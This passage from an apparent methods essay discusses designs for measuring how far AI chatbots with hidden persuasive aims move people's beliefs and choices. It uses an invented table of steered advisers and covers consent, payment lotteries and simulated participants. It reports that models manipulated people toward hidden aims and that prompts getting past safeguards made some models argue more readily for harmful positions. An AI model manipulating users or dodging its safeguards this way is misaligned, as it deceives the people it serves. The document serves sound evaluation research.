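Using this method, Bardsley and Sausgruber found that imitation makes people give more. Bardsley's original experiment produced results similar to those of Joachim Weimann's 1994 study, which used deception. This is encouraging, but nobody randomly assigned people to one study or the other, so the comparison cannot rule out moderate differences. The formula also covers only earnings. A participant who sees five generous strangers on her screen knows the odds are 12 to 1 that they aren't real, and she may feel less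 grateful to them than if she were sure they were.

### A worked example with ten advisers

Suppose each participant has ten short conversations about savings, each with a different adviser and a different pair of unfamiliar funds. The researchers truthfully tell participants that eight advisers are neutral, that two have instructions to promote one of the funds, and that participants will learn which two at the end. Other groups have a different number of advisers with these instructions, and the researchers tell them the correct number too. The figures below are invented and show how many points on a 100-point scale people move towards the fund the adviser recommends.

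| Steered advisers, as participants know | Effect of neutral advisers | Effect of steered advisers |
|---|---|---|
| None of ten | 20 | (none present) |
| One of ten | 18.5 | 11 |
| Two of ten | 17 | 10 |
| Five of ten | 12.5 | 7 |

When two of the ten advisers are steered, suspicion also causes a neutral adviser to lose three of its 20 points. This makes it harder to measure how well people tell good advice from bad, because a participant who distrusts every adviser will resist the steered ones without having recognised them.

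An evaluator can vary the number of steered advisers to estimate the effect they would have if nobody suspected anything. In the table, their effect falls by one point for each additional steered adviser, so extending the line back to zero steered advisers gives 12 points. The neutral advisers provide a second estimate. When two of the ten advisers are steered, the neutral ones lose 15% of their effect. If the steered ones lose the same share, their measured 10 points are 85% of the effect they would have without suspicion, which would be about 11.8 points.

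The weak point is extending the line to zero, because people may hardly distinguish one steered adviser from two but react strongly to learning that there are any at all. The evaluator can check this for neutral advisers by truthfully telling a group with ten neutral advisers that all ten are neutral. Here the line through the other three results for neutral advisers reaches 20 points at zero, which matches that group's result. If the group had moved 26 points, the line would have been six points too low at zero, and the estimate for steered advisers would probably have been too low as well.

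Suspicion also changes during a conversation. Suppose steered advisers are three times as likely as neutral ones to keep returning to the same fund. A participant who initially sees a 20% chance that her adviser is steered should raise her estimate to 43% after noticing this habit. Steered advisers would then lose more trust than neutral ones, and the second estimate would understate the hidden effect. Participants who believe they have already identified both steered advisers may also become less suspicious in the remaining conversations. The evaluator can prevent this by giving each conversation an independent 20% chance of having a steered adviser, and telling participants so.

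An evaluator may not need to know how persuasive a chatbot is to people who don't suspect it of bias. If a survey found that bank customers think there is about a 30% chance that a chatbot is biased, a test that truthfully told participants the chance was 30% would be more realistic than one in which they believed the chatbot was neutral.

Bardsley's lottery suggests a way to remove the loss of trust. The evaluator could tell participants that their pay depends on one conversation, chosen only from those with neutral advisers. A participant then has no financial reason to be on guard, because her choice affects her pay only if the adviser is neutral. If she acts accordingly, her choices with steered advisers show how she would respond to a steered adviser she trusted. But she may find it hard to trust an adviser even without a financial reason for suspicion, and if she recognises a steered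 one, she may stop paying attention because she knows the conversation can't affect her pay. The idea needs a pilot study, and it would suit investment choices better than opinion ratings, where pay gives participants no reason to answer one way rather than another.

### Consent weeks before the conversation

Researchers could also get consent well before the persuasion attempt. Participants would agree to use an assistant for two months, knowing that at some point it will argue for something without warning them. By the time it does, most of them will probably have stopped watching for this.

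Two pieces of evidence suggest this could work. In the older forewarning studies, a delay of a few minutes removed most of a warning's average effect. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, people with the secretly biased assistant were hardly more suspicious than the control group, although everyone had agreed that they might be shown persuasive information. However, the researchers did not randomly vary how long people waited. Telling people that they might see persuasive information also discloses much less than telling them that their own assistant will try to persuade them.

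The design works only to the extent that participants forget what they agreed to. Forgotten consent is still better than none, since people who object can decline at the start, but it does little to help someone who would have changed her mind later. The evaluator could remind a random half of the participants about the agreement in the week before the steered conversation. Comparing the two halves would show how much of the result depends on forgetting. If the reminder makes no difference, every later study can include it.

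Long studies lose external validity in a different way, because few people join them. Velez and colleagues invited voters to theirs, and fewer than one in a thousand signed up. People willing to use a research team's assistant in their daily lives for two months may trust AI more than most people do. The assistant may also get few chances to argue, as happened with basic income. Evaluators could schedule a weekly conversation about money and steer one of the eight conversations, but participants would then have to discuss a topic they might never have raised.

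### Real charities, products and payments

Researchers can use real stakes instead of invented ones, as in the experiments with Save the Children and sponsored e-books. Participants then know exactly what their decision will do. Researchers can combine real stakes with any of the other designs.

The main loss is that researchers can study fewer questions, because they can't expose participants to harmful products or large losses. Participants also have existing opinions about names they recognize. Someone who already admires Save the Children is easier to persuade to donate to it, and the result may not hold for a charity she has never heard of. Researchers can avoid this problem with funds by hiding their names, but a charity's identity is part of why people give to it.

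Evaluators can raise the stakes somewhat by paying participants at random. Economists often let participants make several decisions and then carry out one chosen at random, a practice from which Bardsley developed his lottery. An evaluator with 2,000 participants could ask each of them to allocate £100 between funds and tell them that one person in 50, drawn at random, will receive the proceeds. If the funds keep their value, this costs about £4,000, compared with £200,000 for paying everyone. The offer is honest, but participants may take a 2% chance of £100 less seriously than a certain £100.

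### Tests without human targets

A developer can avoid deceiving people by running the evaluation without human participants. Another AI model can play the bank customer, or researchers can just count how often the chatbot tries to manipulate her.

Kowal and colleagues took the second approach in 2025 with the Attempt to Persuade Eval benchmark. One model plays the persuader, a second plays the person it talks to, and a third judges whether the first is trying to persuade the second. The topics include conspiracy theories and plainly harmful acts. Many models were often willing to argue for harmful positions, and prompts designed to get around their safeguards could make them more so. These results concern what a model will attempt, which can be measured without persuading anyone.

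Even attempts at manipulation are hard to count reliably. When two trained people independently labelled 98 turns from the conversations collected by Shen and colleagues, they chose the same manipulation tactic only 55% of the time. They agreed much more closely on how strongly the AI had pursued its hidden aim, though they rated only 17 conversations. A benchmark that measures whether a model pursued a harmful aim is therefore probably more reliable than one that counts its appeals to guilt or fear. Using a simulated partner may also affect the count, since Google DeepMind's model used manipulative cues at a higher rate in synthetic dialogues.

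Attempts also predict success poorly, as several of the studies with hidden aims found. Measuring success without human participants requires a model to predict how people's beliefs would change. Shen and colleagues tested this with the conversations from their study. They gave four models the transcript, the belief in question and the person's initial rating, and asked for the final rating. Predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46. The models did far better than the manipulation detectors had on the same conversations.

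A correlation of 0.46 is still modest. Predicting the average change for everybody, without using the transcripts, would have given a typical error of about 22 points. GPT-4o, the best of the four models, had a typical error of 20, and the others were between 21 and 22. Telling the models about the person's age, personality and values did not consistently help.

Developers mostly want the average effect. Individual errors partly cancel in an average, but simulating more conversations does not remove systematic errors. On average, GPT-4o predicted 1.3 points too little belief change, and Llama 3.1 predicted 2.8 points too much. The actual average change was only about three points, by a rough calculation from the published effect size, so Llama predicted nearly twice the true figure. Llama was also less accurate when the persuader had a harmful aim, because it overestimated how much people's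 beliefs would change. An evaluator using it to compare a harmful chatbot with a helpful one would have exaggerated the difference.

These tests were easier than a full simulation because the models were given what real people had said. A model simulating a customer also has to generate the doubts and questions a real customer would raise. But all four models date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may predict people considerably better. A developer can test this by having a new model predict the results of persuasion experiments published after its training data ends.

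Until simulations pass such a test, they are most useful for deciding which experiments to run on people. A developer with 20 versions of a chatbot could simulate all of them and recruit participants only for the three that look most persuasive, so it would have to mislead far fewer people. However, it could discard a version whose tactics work on humans but not on models.

### Which claims each design can support

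Several of these designs work well together. An evaluator could use real payments, tell participants the odds that their adviser is steered, and use opposite instructions to bound the demand effect. The table assumes that each design is used alone and run well.

| Design | What participants know | Claim it can support | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance consent to deception | The researchers have misdescribed something | "The chatbot moves people this far when they don't know its aim but expect some deception" | Possibly some of the effect, through suspicion; people who decline |
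| Asking a similar group | Nothing about the deception | "The chatbot moves unsuspecting volunteers this far" | The participants' own consent |
| Stated odds | Some advisers are steered, and how many | "The chatbot moves people this far at this level of suspicion" | Trust in honest advisers; certainty about the effect at zero suspicion |
| Payment only for conversations with neutral advisers | Some advisers are steered, but none of those conversations will count | "People who act as if they trust the chatbot choose this fund this often" | Natural trust; simple instructions |
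| Consent weeks earlier | The assistant will argue for something at some point | "The chatbot moves regular users this far when they are not on guard" | People unwilling to join a long study; consent that participants still remember |
| Real stakes | What their decision will actually do | "The chatbot changes what people do with small sums" | Harmful products and large losses |
| Simulated participants | (no human participants) | "This version deserves a human test before that one" | Reliable estimates of how far people would move |
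| Counting attempts | (no human participants) | "The model tries to persuade people of harmful things this often" | Any measure of whether it succeeds |
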